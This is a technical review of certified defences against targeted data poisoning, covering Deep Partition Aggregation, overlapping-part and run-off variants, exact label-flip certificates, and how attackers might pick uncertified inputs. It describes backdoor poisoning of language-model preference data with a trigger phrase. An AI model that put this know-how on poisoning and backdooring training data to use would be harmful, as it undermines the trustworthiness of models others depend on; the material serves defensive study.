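# Target selection and forced abstention under pointwise data-poisoning certificates

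## Pointwise poisoning certificates and the inputs they leave uncertified

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Developers gather much of their data from users and the open web and cannot check every item, so outsiders can often tamper with it, perhaps just by opening an account and posting. Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change how the model handles one or a few specific inputs, such as a particular message that a spam filter should let through.

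Many defences try to find and remove poisoned examples, or train in a way that reduces their effect. Attackers then adapt, a history that Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) describe in *Run-Off Election* as something of a cat-and-mouse game. Certified defences try to avoid this cycle with a proof that holds against every attack up to a stated size. That size, called the attacker's budget, is the number of training examples the attacker may insert or delete. Modifying an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

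A pointwise certificate proves that no poisoning within a given budget changes the prediction on one particular test input. The largest budget for which this proof holds is the input's certified radius, which varies considerably between inputs. An input is uncertified if its radius is smaller than the budget under consideration. A working attack on an uncertified input may or may not exist, but an attacker who can choose any target has a reason to look among these inputs. Besides trying to change the prediction, the attacker might try to force a tie between two classes or make the system abstain from predicting, so that a human reviewer or a simpler model has to act.

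### Guarantees on average accuracy

An older form of guarantee concerns a model's overall accuracy. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a defender who discards outliers and then fits a classifier to the remaining data. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and may add up to εn poisoned examples, where n is the number of clean examples, but may not delete or alter any data.

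They wanted to bound the worst-case test loss, meaning the average penalty for errors on fresh data under the most damaging attack. The argument has three steps. With enough data and suitable regularisation, the test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training examples. That average cannot exceed the loss summed over clean and poisoned examples together and divided by n, because no example has a negative loss. And the fitted model should be much the same if the defender keeps every clean example, including those the outlier filter would have thrown out. What remains to compute is

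M = max over D ⊆ F of [ min over θ of (1/n) · L(θ; clean data ∪ D) ],

where θ stands for the model, L for the summed loss, D for the poisoned examples and F for the region that the filter lets through. Their algorithm alternates between finding the permitted example on which the current model does worst and updating the model against it. For a filter the attacker cannot influence, this produces an upper bound on M and, as a by-product, a candidate attack that often comes close to the bound. The first and third steps are approximations, so the certificate is only as good as they are.

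The results depended heavily on the dataset and the filter. With a filter that uses the true centre of each class, which no real defender knows, the certified error was at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish, even with poison amounting to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. A more realistic filter has to estimate the centres from data that already contain the poison. With that filter, 30% poison raised the error on the handwritten digits to 40%.

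Even a low bound on overall error offers little assurance about one particular input. A 7% bound allows 70 errors per thousand inputs, and the attacker may be able to influence which inputs those are. Steinhardt and colleagues explicitly considered attacks on overall performance, which they compare to denial of service, rather than attacks on individual examples. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) note that guarantees for single inputs are easy to convert into a statement about a population, while the reverse is hard. They also give a reason to expect radii to differ between inputs. Some inputs take more training data to learn than others (a handwritten 1 is usually easier than a 6, an 8 or a 9), so one would not expect them all to be equally vulnerable.

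### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which they believed provided the first pointwise certificates against an attacker who may insert and delete training examples at will.

1. Choose a number k of parts. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number, to every training example, and let the remainder on division by k decide which part the example goes into. For images they simply added up the pixel values.
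2. Train one classifier on each part. These are the base classifiers.
3. At test time, run all k base classifiers on the input and count the votes for each class. The class with the most votes is the prediction. If several classes share the highest count, the one with the smallest class number wins.

The proof requires the hash to depend on the example alone. If the hash depended on the example's position in the file, one insertion near the top could shift every later example into a different part and change every classifier. The proof also requires training to be deterministic, so that an untouched part always yields the same classifier. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the examples in each part and fixing the random seed.

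Write n(c) for the number of votes for the winning class c, and n(c′) for the votes of any other class c′. The certified radius is

r = ⌊ ( n(c) − max over c′ ≠ c of [ n(c′) + t(c′) ] ) / 2 ⌋,

where t(c′) is 1 if c′ has a smaller class number than c and 0 otherwise, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term t(c′) accounts for the tie rule: a rival with a smaller number wins on equal votes, so it needs one vote fewer.

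For the proof, suppose the clean and poisoned training sets differ by at most r insertions and deletions. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one part, so at most r parts differ. The other parts produce the same classifiers and the same votes, so at most r votes change. The winner loses at most r votes and any rival gains at most r, so the vote gap, the winner's votes minus the strongest rival's, shrinks by at most 2r. The formula picks the largest r for which the winner would still win after that reduction. Several poisoned examples in the same part can change only one vote in total, so the worst case for the defender is one poisoned example per part.

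The argument treats the two training sets alike, so it also applies when the training data is already poisoned. If a dataset contains up to r poisoned insertions, an operator can still train on it, and any prediction with a radius of at least r is the one the clean data would have given. The calculation uses only the vote counts, not the true label, so a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

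The proof concedes a lot to the attacker. It assumes that one poisoned example is enough to turn a base classifier's vote to any class the attacker likes, which Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, identify as the key worst-case assumption behind certificates of this type. The radius that DPA reports is thus a lower bound on what an attacker needs. (Mohgaonkar and colleagues use "certified radius" for the exact breaking point, and call the lower bound the certificate.)

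Counting a modification as two is also conservative. A modified image may move from one part to another, which can change two votes. But the hash that Levine and Feizi used ignores the label, so changing only an image's label leaves it in the same part and can change at most one vote.

### Three inputs in a 50-classifier ensemble

In this example, an ensemble of 50 base classifiers assigns inputs to ten classes, numbered 0 to 9. It predicts class 3 for three test inputs, P, Q and R. The table omits a few votes that are scattered over other classes and do not affect the radius.

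| Input | Votes for class 3 | Strongest rival | Vote gap | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | class 5, with 6 votes | 34 | 17 |
| Q | 25 | class 5, with 19 votes | 6 | 3 |
| R | 25 | class 1, with 19 votes | 6 | 2 |

For P the formula gives (40 − 6)/2 = 17. If an attacker moves 17 votes from class 3 to class 5, the classes tie at 23 votes each, and class 3 keeps the prediction because ties go to the smaller class number. Moving an eighteenth vote would change the prediction to class 5.

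The vote on Q is much closer. Moving three votes makes it 22 to 22, again a tie that class 3 wins, and moving a fourth changes the prediction.

R has the same counts as Q, but its rival is class 1, which wins ties against class 3. Moving three votes creates a tie and so changes the prediction, and the formula gives (25 − 19 − 1)/2 = 2.5, rounded down to 2. The numbering of the classes is arbitrary, but here it saves the attacker one training example compared with Q.

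### Certified accuracy and what it leaves out

Researchers usually summarize the radii of a whole test set as certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least a given budget. At a budget of zero, this is ordinary accuracy on clean data, and it never rises as the budget grows. At a budget of 9, P counts towards certified accuracy if its true class is 3, but Q and R do not count whatever their true class.

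Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three image benchmarks: MNIST (handwritten digits, 60,000 training images), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 training images) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes, 39,209 training images). They report median certified robustness, the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts (k) | Accuracy of one base classifier | Clean accuracy of the ensemble | Budget at 50% certified accuracy |
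|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the ensemble classifies half of the test images correctly and certifies them at a budget of 9. It misclassifies another 29.84% without any poisoning, so an attacker who only wants an error gains nothing by poisoning those. The ensemble classifies the remaining 20% or so, about 2,000 of the 10,000 test images, correctly but with a radius of 8 or less. An attacker with a budget of 9 might turn these right answers into wrong ones, and no certificate rules this out. Q and R would be among these images if class 3 is their correct class.

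Misclassified images also have radii. If P's true class were 5, the ensemble's wrong prediction would still be certified up to a budget of 17. The inputs that don't count toward certified accuracy are therefore not the same set as the uncertified inputs, and a published curve alone gives the size of only the first set.

A budget of nine insertions or deletions is 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set and covers only four arbitrary modifications. The corresponding budgets are 509 for MNIST, about 0.85% of the training set, and 20 for GTSRB, about 0.05%. As Levine and Feizi point out, certified accuracy allows the attacker to use the whole budget separately against each test input, although a real attacker must use one poisoned training set for all of them.

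### How many parts to use

More parts mean more votes, which allows a larger gap, but the radius can never exceed k/2. With 50 parts, a unanimous vote for class 0 reaches the limit of 25. A unanimous vote for any other class has a radius of 24, because an attacker who moves 25 votes to a lower-numbered class creates a tie, and the lower-numbered class wins ties.

More parts also mean less data for each classifier. On CIFAR-10, each part holds about 1,000 images when there are 50 parts, but only 50 images when there are 1,000. With less data, the base classifiers get worse, so their votes scatter and the gaps narrow again. In the results above, this second effect outweighs the first on two of the three datasets. Going from 50 to 100 parts on GTSRB cut the budget at 50% certified accuracy from 20 to 4, and with 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10 the ensemble is right less than half the time even without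 an attack. On MNIST, where a few dozen images are enough to learn something useful, going from 1,200 to 3,000 parts still raised the budget at 50% certified accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy by two and a half points.

Wang and colleagues suspect that this trade-off reflects a limit on any defence. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input accurately, then no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. They proved this in several idealised settings, including classes with Gaussian distributions. DPA comes within a constant factor of the limit when it uses the most data-efficient learner, because N examples can be split into N/n parts of size n and the radius is at most half the number of parts. If the conjecture is right, large improvements must come from learners that need less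 data.

Certified radii are more limited on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran DPA on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, using between 3 and 16 parts. With 16 votes, the radius can be at most 8. Training time was not the obstacle to using more parts, because they made the base networks narrower as their number grew. All 16 took 2.9 hours in total to train, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-width network. They suggest estimating the number of usable parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples the task requires.

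### Certified figures since 2020

Later work has improved on the DPA results while keeping the same basic design. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced overlapping parts, so that each example reaches a small, fixed number of classifiers. Certified accuracy rose by at most 3.05 points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB.

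Rezaei and colleagues added a second round to DPA's vote. In it, every base classifier votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher, so classifiers that first voted for other classes also affect the result. Input Q has six such classifiers. If all six score class 3 above class 5, the second round ends 31 to 19 and Q's radius rises from 3 to 6. If all six score class 5 higher, it ends 25 to 25 and the radius drops to 0. The second round also gives the attacker new options, such as eliminating the leading class in the first round or replacing the runner-up with a stronger opponent. The certificate has to use whichever attack needs the fewest poisoned samples.

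Their highest figures combine this run-off with a more compute-intensive ensemble, in which each base classifier averages several networks that differ only in their random seeds. On CIFAR-10, with 50 parts and 32 networks per part (1,600 networks), certified accuracy was 61.51% at a budget of 10, 51.83% at 18 and 47.61% at 20. The budget at which half the test set is certified has therefore roughly doubled since DPA. That result warrants some caution, because going from 16 to 32 networks per part raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 10 from 52.71% to 61.51% but made almost no difference on GTSRB (77.84% and 77.93%). At a budget of 20, the GTSRB figure was 58.38%, against about 50% for DPA. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, certified accuracy was 69.67% at a budget of 400 and 44.81% at 500, where the original DPA with 3,000 parts still has higher certified accuracy.

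Improving the base classifiers may help more than improving the voting rule. Wang and colleagues replaced the standard data augmentation, the random distortions that add variety to a small training set, with a stronger published recipe, then increased the number of parts until the base classifiers' accuracy fell back to its old level. For similar certified accuracy, the poisoning budget that DPA tolerates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. Tripling the GTSRB budget of 20 gives about 60, which no ensemble of 50 classifiers can reach under any voting rule of this kind.

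As of 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still call partition ensembles the state of the art against general poisoning, and recent papers extend them to other settings. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DPA with random noise on the test input to certify against an attacker who changes both the training data and the test input. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies DPA to text by treating the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) as a classification. A separate line of work, including *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), certifies the training of a given model without voting.

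Certified budgets are far larger when attackers can only flip labels. Because the images are then trustworthy, every base classifier can learn its visual features from all of them. Levine and Feizi used this idea in a variant of DPA with 1,000 parts, which certified half of the CIFAR-10 test set against 392 label flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues dropped the assumption that one flip is enough to turn a base classifier. For an idealised, infinitely wide network, they computed how many flips each base classifier can withstand and added up the results across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images were certified against 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 flips with 1,000 parts. These medians leave out misclassified images, so they are not comparable with the 392. Vote counting alone could never certify an ensemble of 10 against more than 5 flips. For base classifiers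 as robust as these, most of the gap between a DPA radius and a successful attack comes from assuming that one flip turns a base classifier.

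## Whether an uncertified input can be attacked

Input Q in the 50-classifier example has a certified radius of 3, which makes it uncertified against an attacker with a budget of 9. It does not follow that nine poisoned examples are enough to change its prediction. What matters to an attacker is the true cost, the smallest number of insertions and deletions that would actually change the prediction. A practical attack may need many more changes than that, because attackers rarely find the best possible poison. For every input,

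certified radius < true cost ≤ cost of a known attack.

Flipping Q therefore takes at least 4 poisoned examples, but the vote counts put no upper limit on the number needed. If somebody flipped Q with 60 poisoned examples, the minimum would be between 4 and 60, and it would still be unclear whether a budget of 9 is enough.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an attacker within the budget could change, and complete if it certifies every prediction that no such attacker could change. DPA is sound but not complete, while an exact method is both. An exact method's radius is always one less than the smallest number of training-set changes that would alter the prediction, so any input it leaves uncertified can be attacked within the budget.

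### Searching for a small change that works

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest number of training-set changes that can flip a prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction, using undefended logistic regression models that sort texts into two classes. Trying every set is infeasible, so they used influence functions, which estimate from the trained model how far a prediction would move if a given example had been missing. Their algorithm removes the examples with the largest estimated effect until the prediction should flip, then repeats the estimate to look for a smaller set among them. Retraining without those examples shows whether the prediction actually flips.

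The results varied a lot between datasets. With word counts as features, the search found a set for 78% of the film reviews, averaging 151 examples, and retraining confirmed practically all of these flips. Removing a single training example was enough to flip the prediction for one review. For graded essays, the search found a set only 12% of the time. On tweets, using features from the language model BERT, it found a set for 90% of inputs, but only 68% flipped after retraining. A failed search does not show that an input is safe, since a better search might succeed. The model's confidence was only a partial guide, because some confident predictions depended on few examples.

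Attacks that change labels may be easier. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples could always flip a prediction. The models were again undefended two-class models trained with a convex loss.

### What one poisoned example can do to a vote

To attack a voting ensemble, an attacker has to change the votes of several separately trained models, and DPA's proof assumes that one poisoned example is enough for each. For Q, this worst case holds if, for example, four of the 25 classifiers that vote for class 3 would each switch to class 5 after a single change to their part of the data. On CIFAR-10, one image among about 1,000 would have to switch a classifier's vote on Q to class 5. Some classifiers may be that fragile. If few of them are, changing the prediction on Q takes more than four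 poisoned examples.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues worked out how much higher it is when the attacker can only flip labels. Their method, EnsembleCert, needs a cost ρ(i, c) for every base classifier i and every class c. This is the smallest number of labels in the classifier's part that an attacker must flip to make it vote for c, and it is zero if the classifier votes for c already. To make a rival class c′ win, the attacker chooses a final vote v(i) for each classifier so as to

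minimise Σ ρ(i, v(i)) over all classifiers i, subject to c′ winning the vote.

The lowest of these minimums over all rival classes is the true cost, and the certified radius is one less.

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, because each classifier must end up with exactly one vote. With 50 classifiers and ten classes, there are 10⁵⁰ possible combinations of final votes, but the problem can be simplified by requiring c′ to overtake only the current winner, not every other class. If a third class wins instead, the prediction has still changed, and the calculation for that class covers the attack.

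The attacker also has few changes worth considering for each classifier. A classifier that votes for the winner can be switched to c′, which closes the gap by two votes, or to whichever other class requires the least poisoning, which closes it by one. Switching a classifier that votes for a third class helps only if it moves to c′, which also closes the gap by one. Finding the combination of changes that closes the gap with the least poisoning is a form of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most value under a weight limit. A standard algorithm solves it for each rival c′ in time that grows with the square of the number of classifiers.

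Suppose that Q's classifiers had the following costs (the numbers are invented, and every classifier in a row has the same cost).

| Change in one classifier's vote | Gap closes by | Label flips needed | Classifiers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| From class 3 to class 5 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| From class 3 to its cheapest other class | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| From a third class to class 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The vote is 25 to 19 and class 3 wins ties against class 5, so the attacker has to shift the margin by seven votes. Moving all six classifiers that vote for neither class to class 5 takes 18 flips, and moving one class 3 voter to a class other than 5 takes 4. Class 5 then wins by 25 votes to 24 after 22 flips. Switching four classifiers from class 3 to class 5, the attack that the vote count suggests, would take 40. Unless another class can be made to win with fewer flips, 22 is the minimum needed to change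 the prediction, and Q's exact radius is 21, seven times what vote counting can prove.

The values ρ(i, c) come from a companion method, ScaLabelCert. It uses the fact that training an infinitely wide neural network is equivalent to a kernel method, in which the score of a test input is a sum of the training labels, weighted by how similar each training example is to the input. In the versions that Mohgaonkar and colleagues use, the weights do not depend on the labels, so each flip has a fixed, known effect. With two classes, the best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, largest first, until their contributions add up to more than half the total score. With more classes, the exact number of flips needed to reach a specified class is hard to compute, so they bound it from above and below. The resulting bounds for the ensemble largely coincided in their experiments.

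They obtained the earlier CIFAR-10 result this way, where the median was 26.5% higher with 10 parts than with 1,000. With 1,000 parts, knowing the costs is no longer better than counting votes. The difference was larger on MNIST, where the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

These figures are for strongly regularised classifiers, which a penalty during training keeps from fitting individual examples too closely. With weak regularisation on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts, and knowing how many flips it took to change each classifier's vote added very little. Such classifiers come close to the worst case, so an attacker may need hardly more flips against an ensemble of them than the vote count implies.

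Splitting the data may reduce robustness when the base classifiers are already robust. On CIFAR-10, a single unpartitioned model still had some certified test images at 1,000 label flips (2% of the training labels), whereas Levine and Feizi's ensemble had none beyond 500. In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, a single model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble had dropped to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues leave open whether partitioning generally increases or reduces robustness.

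### Exact certificates for a single model

ScaLabelCert is a faster descendant of LabelCert, which *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) describes as the first exact certificate for neural networks against any poisoning attack. The problem is difficult because it has two layers, in which the attacker chooses the labels and the model is then trained on them. For very wide networks, LabelCert replaces the training step with the equations that a fully trained model must satisfy. It then rewrites the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables can only be 0 or 1. If the objective's minimum is positive, no permitted set of label flips changes the prediction. If it is negative, the solution contains a set of labels that does.

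Sabanayagam and colleagues tested this on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, from a few labelled examples. One test used two classes of the citation network Cora-ML and 20 labelled nodes. Against a single flipped label, certified accuracy ranged from 79.1% for the most robust architecture to 22.7% for a model that ignored the links between nodes. Against four flipped labels, no prediction by any model was robust. Because the certificate is exact, four well-chosen flips can change any one of those predictions, though not necessarily all at once.

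LabelCert needs three yes-or-no variables for every labelled example, and its solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues used only 10 or 20 labelled nodes per class, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred labels. ScaLabelCert removes this limit and handles all of CIFAR-10. Both methods cover only label flips and are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks they are approximate, and the approximation improves with width. EnsembleCert also works for ordinary networks, using looser estimates of how much poisoning an attack needs. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this with simple linear base classifiers and certified considerably more than vote counting does, but the heavy computation limited them to a small number of parts.

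*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* offers an exact method for the case where an attacker can replace training examples with arbitrary ones. It encodes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final prediction as one large optimisation problem. So far this has worked only for small linear models. It also assumes a fixed random seed and a fixed data order, in which each poisoned example takes the position of the one it replaces. None of these methods can compute the smallest number of changes that would alter a prediction in the case DPA addresses, where an attacker inserts and deletes arbitrary examples and the base classifiers are ordinary deep networks.

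### Raising the radius with overlapping parts

Finite Aggregation, the method of *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, keeps the assumption that a poisoned example controls votes, but restricts which votes the attacker can control together. DPA divides the training data into k parts, while Finite Aggregation divides it into k × d smaller parts and gives each one to d of its k × d classifiers. Each classifier trains on d of these parts, or about 1/k of the data, as in DPA.

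One poisoned example now reaches d classifiers. Those that vote for the winning class c can each close the gap to a rival c′ by two votes, and those that vote for a third class can close it by one. Those that already vote for c′ are no use to the attacker. An example in part j therefore closes the gap by at most

d + n(c | j) − n(c′ | j),

where n(c | j) is the number of votes for c among the d classifiers that use part j. To certify a budget r, one adds up the r largest of these values and checks that the sum does not exceed the vote gap, or the gap minus one if c′ wins ties. An attacker on DPA can pick out classifiers that vote for the winner one at a time. Here they come in fixed groups, and most groups contain some classifiers that are less useful.

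The paper illustrates this with a picture of a cat. Under DPA, six classifiers cast three votes for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned example can turn a cat vote into a dog vote and produce a 2–2 tie. Under Finite Aggregation with d = 2, twelve classifiers vote in the same proportions, with six for cat and two for each of the others. Each part of the training data feeds two classifiers, which in this example vote for different classes. One poisoned example can therefore at most remove one cat vote and add two dog votes, leaving cat ahead 5 to 4.

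The largest gain on CIFAR-10, 3.87 points, came at a budget of 10 with k = 50 and d = 32. Clean accuracy barely changed (70.15% and 70.44%), as expected when each classifier is trained on the same amount of data. This setup requires training 1,600 networks instead of 50.

Part of the improvement comes from the better proof alone. It gave a larger radius than DPA-style counting on the same 1,600 trained networks for 37.92% of the test images, though usually by only one. On MNIST, with 38,400 networks, the radius was larger for 58.01% of the images, by 17.91 on average. The networks and inputs were the same under both methods, so some inputs left uncertified by DPA-style counting were never attackable within the budget.

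### Forcing one particular wrong answer

The usual certificate covers any change in the prediction, but an attacker may want a specific wrong answer, which can require much more poisoning. For example, an ensemble of 100 classifiers might vote as follows, with ties going to the smaller class number.

| Class | Votes | Votes to move to make this class win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | already wins |
| 1 | 38 | 2 |
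| 2 | 15 | 17 |
| 3 | 7 | 22 |

The certified radius is 1, because moving two votes from class 0 to class 1 changes the prediction. But an attacker who needs the model to predict class 3 has to move 22 votes, since class 3 must overtake both class 0 and class 1.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker introduce an algorithm for this calculation, Targeted Partition Aggregation. It always moves votes from the current leading classes to the target. In the example, it first moves two votes from class 0, leaving classes 0 and 1 tied at 38 and class 3 with 9. It then takes ten votes from each of classes 0 and 1, keeping them level, until class 3 leads by 29 votes to 28. (The paper's formula gives the target's final count, 29. Subtracting the seven votes it started with gives the 22 votes moved.) No other order needs fewer votes, because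 every vote taken from a leading class also lowers the total that the target must beat. The result is again a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples, since the algorithm keeps DPA's worst-case assumption.

The difference matters most for language models, which choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Replacing "You" with "To" at the start of a reply changes the output but may do no harm. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, where an attacker cannot change the output at all, from validity, where the attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output. They divided a dataset of human preferences between helpful and harmless replies into 20 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. The table shows how often they could certify that an attacker cannot change the first token of the reply, and how often they could certify that an attacker cannot change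 it to the first token of a specified unsafe reply.

| Model | Any change, budget 5 | Unsafe token, budget 5 | Any change, budget 9 | Unsafe token, budget 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 99.1% | 45.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 98.5% | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 95.6% | 22.5% | 38.6% |

The comparison is not exact, because they sampled the replies slightly more randomly in the test for any change. Much of the advantage also disappears at a budget of 9, close to the limit of 10 for 20 voters. Changing the voting rule had a comparable effect. With the run-off vote that Rezaei and colleagues proposed, Ghitu and Wicker certified 62.0%, 42.4% and 53.9% of first tokens against any change at a budget of 9. These figures are higher than those for the unsafe token under ordinary voting.

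The same paper reports much larger radii for a model that chooses which software tool to call. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples, covering 150 tools, into 500 parts of 100. The median radius was 249, about 0.5% of the training data. However, they treated every other valid tool call as unsafe, so the test was close to certifying against any change. A radius so near the maximum also means that the classifiers were almost unanimous, and when a vote is unanimous, forcing a chosen answer takes no more poisoning than forcing any other. The large radius therefore comes more from the number of parts and the classifiers' agreement than from the targeted calculation. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, and took 150 seconds per call on a single GPU that ran the models one after another.

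### What an attacker learns from a missing certificate

An attacker who knows an input's radius knows that any attack with a budget up to that number will fail. For larger budgets, the radius is a reasonable hint about which inputs to target, but it may rank them in the wrong order. In the invented example above, Q has a radius of 3 but takes 22 label flips to attack. Another input might have a vote of 30 to 18 and a radius of 6, but depend on classifiers that each switch after a single flip, so that seven flips are enough. An attacker who started with the smallest radius would choose Q and need about three times as many flips.

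Even the radius may be hard for an attacker to find out, because it depends on vote counts that exist only after training, and the attacker has to poison the data before then. Since DPA is deterministic, an attacker with the full training data and code could train an identical ensemble and count its votes. Any other attacker would have to estimate the votes from a copy trained on similar data. The certificates hold in either case because they assume an attacker who knows everything.

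An attacker also cannot tell from a narrow vote what the poisoned examples should look like. Exact methods do provide this information: LabelCert's solution includes the labels to flip, and the mixed-integer method for arbitrary replacements produces the worst-case poisoned examples. Where such a method is feasible, a defender who computes the minimum number of poisoned examples needed to change a prediction also obtains a working attack.

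Some evidence suggests that practical attacks on voting ensembles fall well short of the worst case. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than 20 voters could be certified against, so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever the prompt ended with a fixed phrase. This is a backdoor attack, which also requires changing the input at test time. In the most successful case, the attack raised the share of replies that mentioned the subject by 48.9 percentage points in a single model but by only 5.7 points in the ensemble, and the ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons. However, each ensemble member trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so the members may have learned less from the poison. The attack was also an existing one for single models. An attacker who tailored the poison to the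 vote, and concentrated on prompts where the vote was close, might do considerably better.

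## Attackers who choose which inputs to target

Each certified radius applies to one input, so how much protection a set of radii provides depends on how many different inputs would suit the attacker. The table's example is a spam filter whose attacker can insert or delete up to b training examples.

| Attacker's target | Example | What the certificates guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A random input | A researcher who tests an attack on randomly picked messages | The attack fails at least as often as the radius is b or more |
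| One fixed input | A company that wants one particular advertisement to get through | The attack fails if that message has a radius of at least b |
| Any of several inputs | A spammer with 40 drafts who needs only one to get through | The attack fails if all 40 drafts have a radius of at least b |
| Any input at all | Someone who only wants to show that the filter can be fooled | The attack fails if every possible message has a radius of at least b |

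Choosing a target does not weaken any single certificate, because each proof already covers an attacker who knows the input in advance. But an average over the test set directly describes only random targets. On CIFAR-10, for example, an attacker with a budget of 9 and a random target image can turn a right answer from DPA with 50 parts into a wrong one at most about 20% of the time. For the company with one advertisement, only the radius of its own message matters. If that radius is below b, there is no guarantee, even if the filter certifies 99% of all messages.

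If an attacker will accept any of several targets, the guarantee against the attack extends only to the smallest of their radii. If inputs P, Q and R from the 50-classifier example are all acceptable, the attacker can concentrate on R, whose radius is 2, and ignore P, whose radius is 17. An attacker who will accept any input at all can also go outside the test set. For example, a spammer can write messages unlike any in the test set, including some on which the base classifiers split almost evenly. Even without a guarantee, an attack may not exist, because changing a base classifier's vote may take more than one poisoned example.

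### Learning when the attacker knows the test input

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) examines when a learner can withstand an attacker who knows the test input, but the learner does not.

1. A training set of m examples and one test example come independently from the same distribution.
2. The attacker sees both and replaces up to b training examples. (A replacement counts as one change here, not two.)
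3. The learner trains on the altered data and predicts the label of the test input.

The adversarial risk is the probability that some permitted attack makes the prediction on a randomly drawn test input wrong. The attacker in this model therefore has a random target.

Their main positive result applies when b grows more slowly than m, for example as √m, and when some model in the class under study fits the distribution without error. Any such class that can be learned without an attacker can also be learned despite one. The learner's risk shrinks towards zero as the data grows, and it can certify nearly every prediction. The proof adapts DPA. In the simplest version, where the attacker may not reorder the data, the learner splits it into √(m·b) parts of √(m/b) examples each, and the attacker can reach at most a share √(b/m) of the parts. With a million examples and a budget of 100, there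 are 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the attacker reaches at most 1% of them. As m outgrows b, the parts get larger and the attacker's share of the votes gets smaller.

The result is very different when the budget is a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues prove this with two rings of points in three-dimensional space, one above the other. Points on the upper ring are labeled +1 and points on the lower ring −1, so a flat plane between them separates the classes perfectly. To attack a target on the upper ring, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower ring. A steeply tilted plane fits the altered labels perfectly, so the poisoned data looks like clean data from a different task. A learner that can solve that task will misclassify the target. With enough data, this works against nearly every target. Each attack changes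 labels only on two short arcs, so it may reduce overall accuracy only slightly.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) derives the lowest risk a learner can achieve when the attacker can replace a share η of the training data. This risk is proportional to d·η, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of models can label in every possible combination. Suppose, for example, that d rare kinds of input each make up roughly a share η of the data, and that the label of one kind reveals nothing about the others. The attacker can then replace every training example of the target's kind, which leaves the learner guessing. Any of the d kinds can be targeted this way, and together they make up about d·η of all test inputs.

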